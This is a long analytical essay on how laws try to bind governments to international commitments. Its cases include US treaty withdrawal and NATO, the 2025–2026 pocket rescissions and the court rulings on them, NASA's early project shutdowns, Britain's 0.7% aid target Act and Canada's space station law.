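The Constitution sets out how the United States makes a treaty but contains no rule for ending one, and practice has changed considerably. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. For most of the nineteenth century presidents and Congress shared the decision. When Congress passed a resolution in 1846 on ending an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan wrote that the president had a duty to "conform" to it.

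President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without congressional approval in 1899. Over the twentieth century this became the usual way to end treaties, and Congress seldom objected. Section 1250A appears to be the first statute forbidding a president to leave a treaty without approval.

The executive branch had long maintained that presidents could withdraw from treaties when Congress was silent, but in 2020 it claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all. The dispute was over the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 law required the president to notify Congress at least 120 days before notifying the other members of a U.S. withdrawal. The Trump administration notified both on the same day, May 22, 2020.

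The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, defended this decision. It called withdrawal a "quintessentially executive" choice and concluded that even a waiting period was unconstitutional. Congress took no formal action in response, and the United States left that November. The opinion was still in place in February 2026. It does not bind courts, but a future president could use its reasoning to justify ignoring section 1250A.

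A court would probably begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Later courts adopted the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. When Congress has prohibited the action, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb," and the president can prevail only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

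No statute prohibited President Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, whereas a president who left NATO without approval would be violating a clear prohibition. The appeals court in the Taiwan case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, upheld Carter's decision partly because it was tied to recognizing the government in Beijing. The judges expressly left open whether a president could leave NATO without such a change of recognition. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside.

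The executive's best precedent is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had required the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked. The department refused because successive presidents had declined to recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. The Supreme Court sided with the department and held that only the president may recognize foreign states. Chief Justice Roberts noted in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

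The majority in *Zivotofsky* emphasized that the country must speak with one voice on recognition, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that this is equally necessary when leaving a treaty. Supporters of presidential power also point to executive officers, whom the president can generally dismiss even though the Senate confirmed them. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court listed recognition and the dismissal of officers the president has appointed among the powers Congress cannot restrict.

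There are good reasons to doubt that treaty withdrawal is an exclusive presidential power. The Constitution gives the Senate a share in making treaties but no role in recognizing governments. The *Zivotofsky* majority described its holding as narrow and declined to endorse a general presidential power over diplomacy. It added that the executive is not free from Congress's ordinary checks "merely because foreign affairs are at issue".

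The historical evidence for a president's power to leave a treaty is also weaker when a statute forbids leaving. Curtis Bradley, a law professor, published a history of treaty termination in 2014 that the Congressional Research Service cites repeatedly. It examined the way longstanding practice can act as a "gloss" on constitutional meaning. On that approach, the twentieth-century record supports a president who leaves a treaty when Congress has not objected. It offers much less support to one who defies a statute by leaving, because presidents had almost never done that. The prevailing scholarly view likewise allows withdrawal under a treaty's own terms unless Congress has expressly prohibited it.

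Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, has argued that leaving an agreement should normally require the same degree of congressional participation as joining it. Under this rule, a president would need legislative approval to leave NATO even without section 1250A. But the rule would also call into question many withdrawals that Congress accepted at the time.

Congress seems to have the stronger case under existing law, mainly because the claim that the president alone may end treaties is recent and the Supreme Court limited its one comparable ruling to the recognition of foreign states and governments. But the Court has never decided who may end a treaty, and its recent decisions on dismissing officials suggest that several justices take a broad view of presidential power.

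### What a court order could achieve

The Supreme Court might also avoid the question, as it did in 1979, though its 2012 ruling in the passport dispute, *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, makes this less likely. The Court held that deciding whether a statute unconstitutionally limits the president is ordinary judicial work, even when the subject is foreign policy.

Standing is a larger obstacle, and the missing provision on legal action matters here. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a suit authorized by the full House or Senate would have a better chance than one brought by individual members, because withdrawal without approval would nullify the chamber's vote. A majority would still have to agree to sue a president who might lead its own party. Private plaintiffs, such as companies that benefit from simplified export and procurement rules for NATO countries or people who hold NATO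 visas, could also argue that withdrawal had harmed them.

Even a successful lawsuit might not settle whether other members still consider the United States a member. International law generally recognizes a head of state's authority to withdraw from a treaty if the treaty permits it and the government follows the treaty's procedure. Other members might therefore regard the United States as having left while an American court was still considering whether the president had acted lawfully. The Open Skies withdrawal remains effective even though the administration did not give Congress the required notice.

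A court could order the president not to leave, but it would be much less likely to supervise how the United States behaved as a member. A lawsuit over that behavior would face the same obstacles as a challenge to withdrawal, and the president could also rely on the power to command the armed forces.

### Membership in name only

A president hostile to NATO has little need to leave it formally. Article 5 of the treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but it requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", words that the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* emphasizes. A president could respond to an attack with a diplomatic protest and argue that this satisfied the treaty.

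Trump said in July 2023 that he had once told NATO leaders "I will not protect you from Russia" if they were "delinquent" in their contributions. The alliance deters attacks partly by making potential enemies expect an American response, so statements like this can weaken it without any legal step towards withdrawal. Section 1250A bars a president from suspending the treaty, and an open refusal to defend any ally might count as suspension. But suspension would be difficult to prove because the treaty leaves so much to each government's judgment.

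A president could also send junior officials to meetings, oppose joint plans, or withhold the American share of NATO's common budget. Another law requires the United States to have a permanent representative at NATO, but it cannot ensure that the representative contributes anything useful. Congress has tried to protect some of the substance of membership separately. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it first certifies to Congress that the reduction is in the national interest.

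The WHO case shows how quickly a member can stop participating. The United States was a member throughout 2025, but it stopped paying and recalled its staff at the start of the notice year. Scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still took part in WHO's 2025 consultation on the seasonal flu vaccine, and a senior American health official told reporters that similar work might continue after the exit.

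Congress can sometimes preserve part of a relationship after a president ends the agreement behind it. When President Carter terminated the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for the United States to supply Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. The act kept military support in American law but did not restore the treaty's promise to defend Taiwan.

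## Money enacted but withheld: the 2025 cuts to international contributions

A president can stop supporting an international organization without withdrawing the United States from it. On August 28, 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion that it had already appropriated for foreign aid and international contributions. The request was a pocket rescission, timed for the last weeks of the fiscal year, so the money expired even though Congress did not agree.

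ITER lost money because appropriators declined to provide it. But appropriators had provided the money withheld in 2025, mostly for aid programmes with a standing authorizing law, the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961.

### The sums

The White House's message to Congress, *Proposed Rescission of Budget Authority* (2025), lists the cuts by account. The totals in the table are sums of the message's figures, except the total for development aid, which comes from the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025).

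| Account | What it pays for | Proposed cut |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to International Organizations | Dues to the United Nations and other bodies | $520.5 million |
| Contributions for International Peacekeeping Activities | The American share of UN peacekeeping costs | $392.5 million |
| Peacekeeping Operations | Training and security missions, mostly outside the UN's own budgets | $445.0 million |
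| Democracy Fund | Grants to promote democracy abroad | $322.3 million |
| Development programmes | Bilateral and other development aid | About $3.2 billion |

The first two accounts most resemble what a joint project would need, because they pay assessed contributions. The White House proposed to cancel about a third of each account's money for the year. It said the cut would end funding for the UN's regular budget and for UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The United States would still owe its assessed contributions if the appropriations were cancelled.

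The message described UN peacekeeping as "fraught with waste and abuse" and cited sexual abuse by peacekeepers, corruption in contracts and the cholera outbreak in Haiti. In its review of the message, GAO repeated its earlier estimate that an American operation comparable to 39 months of UN peacekeeping in the Central African Republic would have cost nearly $5.7 billion. The UN had spent about $2.4 billion.

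Congress had considered cuts to the same dues account weeks earlier. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) reported that Congress had enacted 21 of the president's 22 earlier proposals in July. They included cuts of $33 million and $169 million to contributions to international organizations. The administration could therefore get cuts through Congress when it left enough time for a vote.

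### How the money expired

1. On August 28 the president sent the message to the House. The Senate did not receive it until September 8, although the Impoundment Control Act requires delivery to both chambers on the same day.
2. On August 29 the Office of Management and Budget changed its instructions to the agencies and moved the money to a line labelled "withheld pending rescission".
3. On September 9, by GAO's count, Congress's 45 days to consider the request began. They would end on October 23.
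4. On September 30 the fiscal year ended, and the agencies lost the power to commit the money.

Delivering the message to the Senate promptly would not have changed the result, because a 45-day period starting August 28 would also have ended in October. All 15 accounts in the message held money in its last year of availability. One balance, $3,360 for development aid, dated from fiscal 2017.

GAO asked the State Department and the U.S. Agency for International Development whether they were withholding the funds, and neither had answered by September 11. The next day, GAO repeated to Congress its 2018 view that agencies must receive such money in time to use it.

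The White House still relies on the lack of an express ban on late requests, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* also defends the practice, describing the withholding as temporary while lawmakers consider the request. If this view is right, a president can cancel any expiring appropriation by sending the request shortly before the money lapses. The administration has also claimed that the money would lapse even if Congress voted against the request, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical analysis from October 2026. GAO has the better reading, because it is hard to see why Congress would have written a procedure for considering these requests if its decision made no difference.

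### What the courts decided

The lawsuits began before the pocket rescission. After Trump froze foreign aid on January 20, 2025, groups that depended on it sued, including the AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition and the Global Health Council. In March, a federal district court ordered the government to make all fiscal 2024 aid money available.

On August 13 a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out that part of the order. Roll Call's headline, *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025), was accurate at the time because the opinion said that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, could sue instead. Two weeks later, on the same day as the president's message, the judges reissued the opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), without that statement.

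In its revised opinion, the D.C. Circuit held that aid groups could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the Impoundment Control Act. In a rewritten footnote, the court left open whether they could use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the appropriations act that had provided the money.

The aid groups then pressed their claims under the appropriations act, which the appeals court had sent back to the district court for a decision (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). On September 3, the district court ordered the government to commit roughly $10.5 billion before the money expired. Two days later, the appeals court issued a brief ruling refusing to suspend the order (*AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State*, D.C. Circuit, 2025). Chief Justice Roberts then paused the order for the money covered by the president's message,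 and on September 26 the full Supreme Court extended the pause.

| Court | What it decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, August 28 | Aid groups cannot sue to enforce the Impoundment Control Act, or present a breach of a statute as a separate constitutional claim | Whether the withholding was lawful, and whether the groups could enforce an appropriations act |
| District court, September 3 | The government had to commit about $10.5 billion by September 30 | The final outcome, since this was a preliminary order |
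| Supreme Court, September 26 | The government could keep withholding $4 billion during the appeals, because it had made a "sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act bars this suit | Whether pocket rescissions are lawful, and a final answer on who may sue |

The Supreme Court ruled preliminarily against the type of suit that the D.C. Circuit had left open. It also found that the groups probably could not get mandamus, a court order compelling an official to perform a clear duty. Its order did not affect the district court's ruling on the other $6.5 billion.

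The Supreme Court's pause was to last only until the appeals ended, but it settled the matter for the $4 billion, which expired four days after the order. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the money would now never reach its intended recipients.

Kagan also pointed out that the government had changed its position. In August it told the appeals court that private groups could still sue to enforce appropriations laws, but a month later it told the Supreme Court that they could not. The government also argued that obeying the district court would mean negotiating with foreign states and international organizations over spending it opposed. Kagan called this "merely a frustration any President must bear", but the majority gave the argument weight.

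The UN dues may not have been part of the case. The president's message covered $4.9 billion, while the Supreme Court put the disputed amount at $4 billion. The difference is close to the $913 million in the two accounts for assessed contributions, and the original claims concerned bilateral aid and security assistance. If those two accounts explain the difference, nobody had sued over the assessed contributions, which are the funds that most resemble a payment to a joint project.

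### The second attempt, in 2026

The administration's pocket rescission of September 2026 covered $810 million from 11 accounts, including money for health and education. It should give the courts a clearer test of the tactic, because the government cannot easily argue that paying for schools interferes with foreign policy.

Vought dismissed GAO's finding against the cancellation by calling the agency "hyper partisan", but some Republicans also objected. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among the members who promised to fight the cancellation. Senate majority leader John Thune said many senators agreed with some of the cuts but that he expected litigation over the process, Freking reported.

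According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, opponents had gone to court by October 7, and no court had yet upheld a pocket rescission on the merits. The think tank argued that the new message undermined the administration's earlier defence. In 2025 the government had said private lawsuits would disrupt a dialogue between the president and Congress, but its 2026 request arrived while the House was in recess. That timing is a good reason to distrust the dialogue argument, though a court could still decide that the act leaves enforcement to the Comptroller General.

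Democrats wanted stricter wording in the next spending bills, and the think tank urged Congress to restore the money and ban the practice before the end of the year. Republicans, by contrast, had advanced a bill in 2025 to cut GAO's funding by about $500 million and bar it from suing under the Impoundment Control Act. If that bill became law and the courts also barred recipients from suing, it is unclear who could enforce the act.

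### Carrying out a budget request before Congress votes

An agency can also damage a project without announcing that it is withholding anything. *Mission Aborted*, an April 2026 staff report by the House Science Committee's Democrats, accuses NASA of carrying out the president's fiscal 2026 budget request in 2025, months before Congress voted on it. The report is partisan, and much of its evidence comes from unnamed whistleblowers, but it also reproduces internal emails and cites a recording of a meeting.

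The clearest example given is the Electrified Powertrain Flight Demonstration, a project to fly hybrid-electric aircraft. In 2021 NASA awarded $179 million to GE Aviation and $74.3 million to a smaller company, magniX, to develop and fly the systems. The whole project was to cost about $655 million.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 30, 2025 | The White House published its full NASA request, with no money for the project. The same day, the project manager told staff to shut it down by September 30. |
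| July 2025 | The House Appropriations Committee proposed $40 million to finish the project, and its Senate counterpart also supported it. |
| Summer 2025 | NASA issued stop-work and termination notices to both companies. |
| September 30, 2025 | Most of the staff had left or moved to other work. |
| January 2026 | Congress provided the $40 million. |
| After January 2026 | NASA revived a smaller version of GE's contract. The staff report says magniX's aircraft will not fly. |

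Half of the planned demonstration was not reinstated when the funding was restored. Under the revised contract, NASA will buy raw data from GE's test flights but will learn much less about how the technology performs.

NASA did not answer CNN's request for comment on the report (Wattles, *‘They are going to be rejected again’*). Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator after these events, responded at a House hearing on April 22. He said the head of aeronautics research had decided that the project was not a priority, and that the project manager had perhaps "used some incorrect wording" in the email (Wall, *'That's just not a winning strategy'*, 2026). He added that NASA had a "long standing practice" of planning for the lowest figure proposed by the House, the Senate or the president. He promised that the agency would follow the law (*House Science Committee Opposes Cuts in NASA’s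 FY2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

Planning for the lowest proposed figure is sensible if the agency only prepares for a cut, but a later appropriation cannot easily restore terminated contracts. On May 30 neither chamber's appropriators had published their figures, so the president's proposal was the lowest by default. An agency that acts on the lowest figure gives the president's request much of the effect of a law whenever that request is the lowest of the three.

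The Democrats' claim that NASA broke the law is harder to assess. As evidence of support for the aircraft project before its shutdown, they quote a committee report and an explanatory statement, which do not normally bind an agency as a statute does. Cristina Chaplain, a former GAO auditor of NASA, told CNN that agencies have some freedom to change or end projects in early development, particularly where Congress's intent is unclear. That is a weak defence of shutting down a project four years into its contracts, but it applies better to AXIS, a proposed X-ray telescope that the report also uses as an example.

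In 2025 the AXIS telescope was one of two finalists for a NASA mission, with $5 million for a year's study. After the budget request proposed ending that class of mission, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center moved most of the telescope's engineers to other work. The team submitted a plan that exceeded the cost limit, and NASA disqualified it in February 2026. The request was not the only cause, since more than 20 team members had taken a government-wide offer to resign and a government shutdown had closed Goddard in autumn 2025. The staff report concedes that AXIS might have lost anyway.

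Congress had little chance to notice any of this through official channels. Agencies are supposed to submit a spending plan within 45 days of an appropriation, but the White House budget office must approve it first. NASA's plan for fiscal 2025 reached Congress in March 2026, almost six months after that year ended. The Impoundment Control Act may not help either, because an agency that moves staff and money to other work within the same account may leave no unspent balance for GAO to find.

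### Terms that change the exposure

The expiry date made the most difference in 2025. The appropriations law for fiscal 2024 provided almost $4 billion for global health until September 30, 2025, and more than $6 billion for HIV/AIDS programmes until September 30, 2028. A rescission message sent in August 2025 could hold back only the global health money until it expired. But spending is also easier to delay when the money lasts longer, as NASA's pause of Gateway showed.

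A deadline for committing the money can reduce that risk. The budget office's instruction in August 2025 applied only to sums that agencies had not yet obligated, and about a third of the year's money for UN dues was still unobligated eleven months into the fiscal year. If Congress had required the State Department to obligate the dues by March 31, and the department had complied, nothing would have been left to withhold in August. The president could have sent a request in January instead, but the 45 days would have ended months before the fiscal year did.

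The Impoundment Control Act makes an exception for laws that require funds to be obligated, but the deadline qualifies only if the statute commands it. GAO concluded that none of the 15 proposals, which included the two accounts for assessed contributions, conflicted with that exception. GAO did not explain its reasoning, but an ordinary appropriation for dues apparently does not qualify, even though the United States owes them.

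Groups with signed contracts did much better than those hoping for new awards, although the D.C. Circuit accepted that an organization can suffer a legal injury by losing the chance to compete for funds. By August 2025 the government had paid nearly everything it owed on existing contracts for work done during the first weeks of the freeze, as required by a part of the March order that it did not appeal. A law that names the recipient, requires an early contract and expressly allows the recipient to sue would answer several of the objections the aid groups faced. An American contractor might also avoid the foreign policy objection more easily than an international organization.

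A right to payment is less useful against an early shutdown like NASA's. GE and magniX could negotiate compensation for their cancelled contracts, but the money would not have brought back the engineers who had already moved on.

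## A spending duty under parliamentary government: the British aid target

An American president may face a Congress that wants something different, but a British prime minister normally leads the majority party in the House of Commons, the elected chamber. The ministers who run a programme can therefore usually win the votes on its budget and change the law behind it. A government hostile to the programme would control both its administration and its funding, which in the United States can be in different hands.

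Parliament must approve each department's annual spending plans, known as estimates. But in a 2021 exchange about aid cuts, Andrew Mitchell MP, a Conservative and former International Development Secretary, told the Leader of the House that this was no use to opponents because estimates "have never been voted down". Whereas Congress can use a spending floor to restrain the president, a British spending duty restrains a majority government mainly through the political damage of breaking or repealing it, and through the courts if the statute allows legal challenges.

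The clearest test is the UK's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*, which made spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid a legal duty. Britain met the target every year from 2013 to 2020 and has missed it every year since, though Parliament has neither amended nor repealed the duty.

### What the Act requires

The 0.7% figure comes from a non-binding 1970 recommendation by the United Nations General Assembly. Britain pledged in 2005 to reach it by 2013, and did so by raising annual aid from £5.9 billion to £11.4 billion. All three main parties promised at the 2010 election to put the target into law. Michael Moore, a Liberal Democrat MP, eventually introduced the bill himself, and the coalition government supported it.

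| Section | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It is the duty of the Secretary of State to ensure" that aid amounts to 0.7% of gross national income in 2015 and every later calendar year | Which countries, organisations or projects receive the money |
| 2(3) | After a miss, the minister must explain it to Parliament and, "if relevant", refer to economic circumstances, fiscal circumstances or events abroad | Parliament does not have to accept the explanation or vote on it |
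| 2(4) | The statement must describe "any steps" the minister has taken to meet the target in the following year | There may be no steps to describe |
| 3 | The statement is the "only means of securing accountability", and a miss does not affect the lawfulness of anything anyone does | Almost nothing for a court to enforce |

The duty in section 1 has no exceptions. Section 2 lists what an explanation for missing the target should cover, but does not expressly permit missing it for those reasons. Ministers have nonetheless treated the list as permission, arguing that the Act "envisages situations" in which departing from the target may be necessary.

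In 2010 a Commons committee examined an almost identical draft and warned that its accountability clauses would give ministers "an easy excuse for not meeting the target". Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, recounts in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target* (2025) that nobody mentioned this warning when the Commons considered Moore's bill, and that a committee of MPs dealt with sections 2 and 3 together in five minutes. In the House of Lords, Lord Forsyth objected that the bill merely created a duty to tell Parliament about a failure and give a reason.

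Meeting the target did not keep the aid budget steady. *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a 2025 note by the official aid watchdog, ICAI, reports that governments treated 0.7% as a ceiling as well as a floor and tried to hit it to within about £100 million. When the economy shrank in 2020, the government cut £1.43 billion from the aid it had forecast for the year and still met the target.

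The international definition of aid also covers some first-year costs of supporting refugees inside the donor country. ICAI's 2026 review shows that these costs rose in Britain from £628 million in 2020 to £4.3 billion in 2023, when they made up more than a quarter of all British aid. The government could therefore count spending on hotels in Britain towards a target that Parliament had adopted to help poor countries.

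### The cut to 0.5% and the July 2021 vote

In November 2020 the government announced that it would spend only 0.5% of national income on aid in 2021, as a temporary response to the pandemic. Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, and Dominic Raab, the Foreign Secretary, said at first that they would look at changing the law, because they could not predict when the public finances would recover. By March 2021 ministers had dropped the idea and argued that the Act already allowed the cut. This also let them avoid introducing a bill that opponents in both chambers could have tried to amend.

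Lord Garnier, a former Solicitor General, rejected the government's reading. He argued that ministers might miss the target but had to aim for it, and could not make the failure legitimate by announcing it in advance. His reading fits the wording of section 1 better than the government's, since a duty to "ensure" a result is hard to reconcile with a plan to miss it. However, section 3 leaves the argument with little practical use.

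In June 2021 Mitchell tried to restore the target through an amendment to an unrelated bill on research funding. The Speaker ruled the amendment out of scope but told the government to let the Commons decide the matter. On July 12 the Treasury set out its terms in a statement that appears in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2021). Aid would return to 0.7% when the official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, confirmed two things "on a sustainable basis":

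1. The government was not borrowing to pay for day-to-day spending.
2. Public debt, excluding the Bank of England's, was falling as a share of national output.

The government promised to check the tests every year. It also promised to return to 0.7% in the next calendar year if MPs rejected its approach.

MPs approved the motion the next day by 333 votes to 298, with Theresa May, a former Conservative prime minister, among its opponents. The text stated only that the House "has considered" the Treasury's statement. In the debate, recorded in the House of Commons' *International Aid* (2021), the Speaker acknowledged that rejecting the motion would have had limited formal consequences. The vote still mattered because ministers had promised to act on a defeat.

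Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told MPs that the only question was when to return to 0.7%. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, replied that the cut was indefinite. The forecaster did not expect Britain to meet the first test in any year of its forecast, and Starmer thought Britain had met it only about five times in thirty years. So far, as Starmer predicted, spending has not returned to 0.7%.

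Lord Fowler, a former Conservative cabinet minister, complained in the Lords that a motion in one chamber had overturned an Act passed by both. The duty legally remained in force, but his complaint was politically fair because ministers budgeted from then on as if the target were 0.5%.

### From 0.5% towards 0.3%

Starmer became prime minister in 2024 and kept the tests he had criticised. On February 25, 2025, he announced that aid would fall to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to help pay for higher defence spending. The Treasury estimated that this would reduce aid by £6.5 billion compared with keeping it at 0.5%.

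The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Statistics on International Development* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), and those for 2027 come from ICAI's estimate. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Year | Share of national income | Aid | Shortfall against 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.50% | £14.1 billion | £5.7 billion |
| 2025 (provisional) | 0.43% | £13.0 billion | £8.1 billion |
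| 2027 (planned) | 0.3% | About £9.4 billion | About £12.5 billion |

The government had planned for aid in 2025 to fall about £500 million short of 0.5% of national income, but it fell more than £2 billion short. *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026), an analysis by the development charity network Bond, attributes about £500 million of the shortfall to unexpectedly high national income and at least £200 million to lower refugee costs. Much of the rest seems to be spending that was delayed until early 2026, although Bond could not get the figures to confirm this.

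The first two causes follow from a change of method in 2025. The government now fixes aid budgets in cash and no longer raises them when national income grows faster than forecast. ICAI welcomed the greater stability for the foreign ministry, which previously had to adjust its own programmes late in the year to hit the target exactly. But even 0.3% is now only a planning figure. A minister said in a written answer of November 27, 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026), that spending might be above or below it in any year. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* calculated that the government was on course to fall £412 million short in 2027.

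Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and inherited these plans. According to *Little Britain or Great Britain?* (Hill 2026), they would cut the foreign ministry's aid spending by a third over three years, after inflation. In October one of Burnham's ministers told the UK Parliament that the government was committed to returning to 0.7% "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow".

### Attempts to go to court

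The International Planned Parenthood Federation, which had lost British funding, sought judicial review of the first cut. In November 2021, the High Court refused to let the case proceed. Worley (2021), in *Judge denies legal challenge against FCDO over UK aid cuts*, reports the federation's account that the judge found the claim late and held that the government could cancel contracts. ICAI says the court also considered the government to be acting within the Act. There was no full hearing, so the decision is weaker authority than a judgment after a trial.

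The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, threatened to bring a second case in May 2025. It argued that the fall to 0.3% was a lasting change of priorities and could not be excused as a response to temporary circumstances. Government lawyers relied on section 3. ONE's own lawyers thought the case was strong on its merits but saw a 50% risk that the court would refuse to hear it, and the group decided not to sue.

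ONE explained its decision in Bond's *Ministers are hiding behind a legal loophole* (2025), citing the cost and the fact that a government that lost in court could change the law. An American president who lost a similar case would have to persuade Congress to change the law. A few weeks after the development minister, Baroness Chapman, had called 0.3% "the new normal", ONE did obtain a written assurance that the cut was temporary.

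### Did the Act fail?

Fox considers the Act a legislative failure. It was meant to give aid a predictable share of national income, but ministers abandoned that share by making statements. Fox sees the law as a gesture that all parties could support because it required little of them, and argues that Parliament should amend or repeal it. Fox also suggests a stronger procedure for such laws, in which a committee examines the minister's explanation and one or both chambers vote on it.

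The other reading is that sections 2 and 3 of the Act worked as intended. They allowed for a missed target and required ministers to account for it. Ministers have reported each miss to Parliament, and both Conservative and Labour governments have kept 0.7% as their stated goal and named conditions for returning to it. Campaigners have used the Act to extract commitments, and ONE believes they are "better off with the 2015 Act than without it".

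The weakness of the explanations counts against this more generous view. The statement on the missed 2024 target, UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025), cites fiscal circumstances, repeats the two tests and reports that the government does not expect to meet them during the current Parliament. It says little about how the government would return to the target, beyond the hope that economic growth will bring down debt. Five months earlier, the same government had announced a much deeper cut to aid.

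The Act also did not require the 2021 vote or the two tests. Those came from pressure by the Speaker and rebellious Conservative MPs, though the legal duty gave the rebels a much better argument than a broken manifesto promise would have. In Parallel Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026), a minister says the government is "required" to conduct the promised annual review in line with the Act, although no section expressly mentions one.

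The Act's effect on spending before 2021 is also doubtful. Britain reached 0.7% two years before the Act passed, when every main party supported the target. Once that support weakened, the Act kept 0.7% as the official goal but did not keep spending at that level. Fox is right about the spending duty, but repeal would also remove the yearly statement, which gives critics their best occasion to ask when spending will be restored.

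### Canada's space station law

Canada also has a parliamentary government, but its law on the International Space Station does much less to commit money than the British aid target does. The Parliament of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) has the stated purpose of fulfilling Canada's obligations under the partners' agreement. It contains no spending target, appropriation or end date, and does not restrict withdrawal.

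It deals instead with problems that Canada could not solve by writing a cheque. A government speaker told the House of Commons in November 1999 that much of the agreement needed no change in Canadian law, but that some parts clearly did, according to openparliament.ca (1999). The Act filled those gaps:

- Canadian courts can try a Canadian crew member for a serious crime committed on the station or on the way there. They can also try a partner's astronaut who endangers a Canadian crew member or damages Canadian hardware.
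- A minister can ask a court to order people to hand over information that Canada needs to comply with the agreement.
- Anyone holding confidential information supplied under the agreement must generally keep it confidential.
- The cabinet can make regulations to carry out the agreement, including the crew's code of conduct.
- When the partners amend the agreement, a minister must update the copy attached to the Act and present the change to Parliament.

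These provisions bind the federal and provincial governments and stay in force without annual renewal. They give partners some assurance about how Canada will treat their astronauts and their secrets, but no assurance that it will pay for a robotic arm or its share of the station's running costs. A Canadian government could stop funding the station without breaching any specific duty in the Act.

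The limited scope has made the law easy to keep. Canada has extended its participation three times, but the official online text of the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) shows no amendment since 2003. The money for those extra years had to come from ordinary budgets.

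## What the cases share, and where they differ

Canada's space station law has lasted partly because it requires so little. Most of the other laws required more, and several failed within a few years. The table shows their status in early December 2026. Two rows cover NASA's large Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). It is a domestic project, but Congress protected it in almost the same terms as the station and Gateway.

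| Case | Strongest words in the law | Who opposed it | What happened | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion test machine, 1980 | Order to design it so that it would run by 1990 | Reagan administration | The department gave up the machine | Under three years |
| International Space Station, 2010 | "shall take all actions necessary" to operate the American segment, now to September 2030 | White House, in its 2018, 2025 and 2026 budget requests | Still operating; Congress extended the date twice | 16 years so far |
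| ITER, 2005 and 2020 | Director "shall coordinate and carry out" American responsibilities | Appropriators, then the second Trump administration | Still a member, with about 60% of the authorized money since 2021 | Membership: 19 years so far. Authorized sums: missed every year |
| Gateway, 2025 | At least $750 million a year "shall be obligated" | NASA's leadership, then the clause's own sponsor | NASA paused it | Under nine months |
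| SLS upper stage, 2022 | "shall continue development" | NASA's leadership | NASA dropped it | About three and a half years |
| Two more SLS rockets, 2025 | At least $1.025 billion a year | White House, in its 2025 request | NASA plans to fly both | 17 months so far |
| World Health Organization (WHO), 1948 | Leave on a year's notice, with dues "met in full" | President Trump | The United States gave notice but did not pay | 77 years, until the first completed withdrawal |
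| NATO, 2023 | President "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" without approval | President Trump, who has threatened to leave | Still a member | Almost three years, untested |
| UN dues and foreign aid, 2025 | Appropriations that expired on September 30 | President Trump | The money expired unspent | Until five weeks before the expiry date |
| British aid target, 2015 | "It is the duty of the Secretary of State to ensure" 0.7% | Conservative and Labour governments | Spending fell to 0.43% in 2025 | Six years |
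| Canada's station law, 1999 | Rules on crime, secrecy and information | Nobody | Still in force | About 27 years so far |

Several of these laws remain in force although governments no longer keep the commitments in them, so a law's survival is a poor guide to whether it worked. NASA has stopped building Gateway, but Congress has not repealed the Gateway clause. The British aid duty stands as Parliament passed it, although ministers no longer meet the target.

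### A hostile president and a supportive Congress

Congress has usually protected a project when it made the final decision. A budget request is only a proposal, so when the White House asked for about a quarter less for the station in fiscal 2026, and for less than half of ITER's previous funding, Congress could write larger figures into the spending bills.

Presidents were more successful when they acted last. The 2025 request to cancel foreign aid reached Congress five weeks before the money expired. The withdrawal from WHO needed no further decision in Washington once the one-year notice period ended. To stop either, Congress would have had to pass a new law, probably over a veto.

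The cases also differed in more than timing, because Congress defended international dues only half-heartedly. Weeks before the 2025 request, it had agreed to smaller cuts in the account that pays them. NATO would be a better test, since Congress has expressly forbidden a president to leave without approval.

The last move can also come too late, as when Congress funded NASA's hybrid-electric aircraft project after most of its staff had gone.

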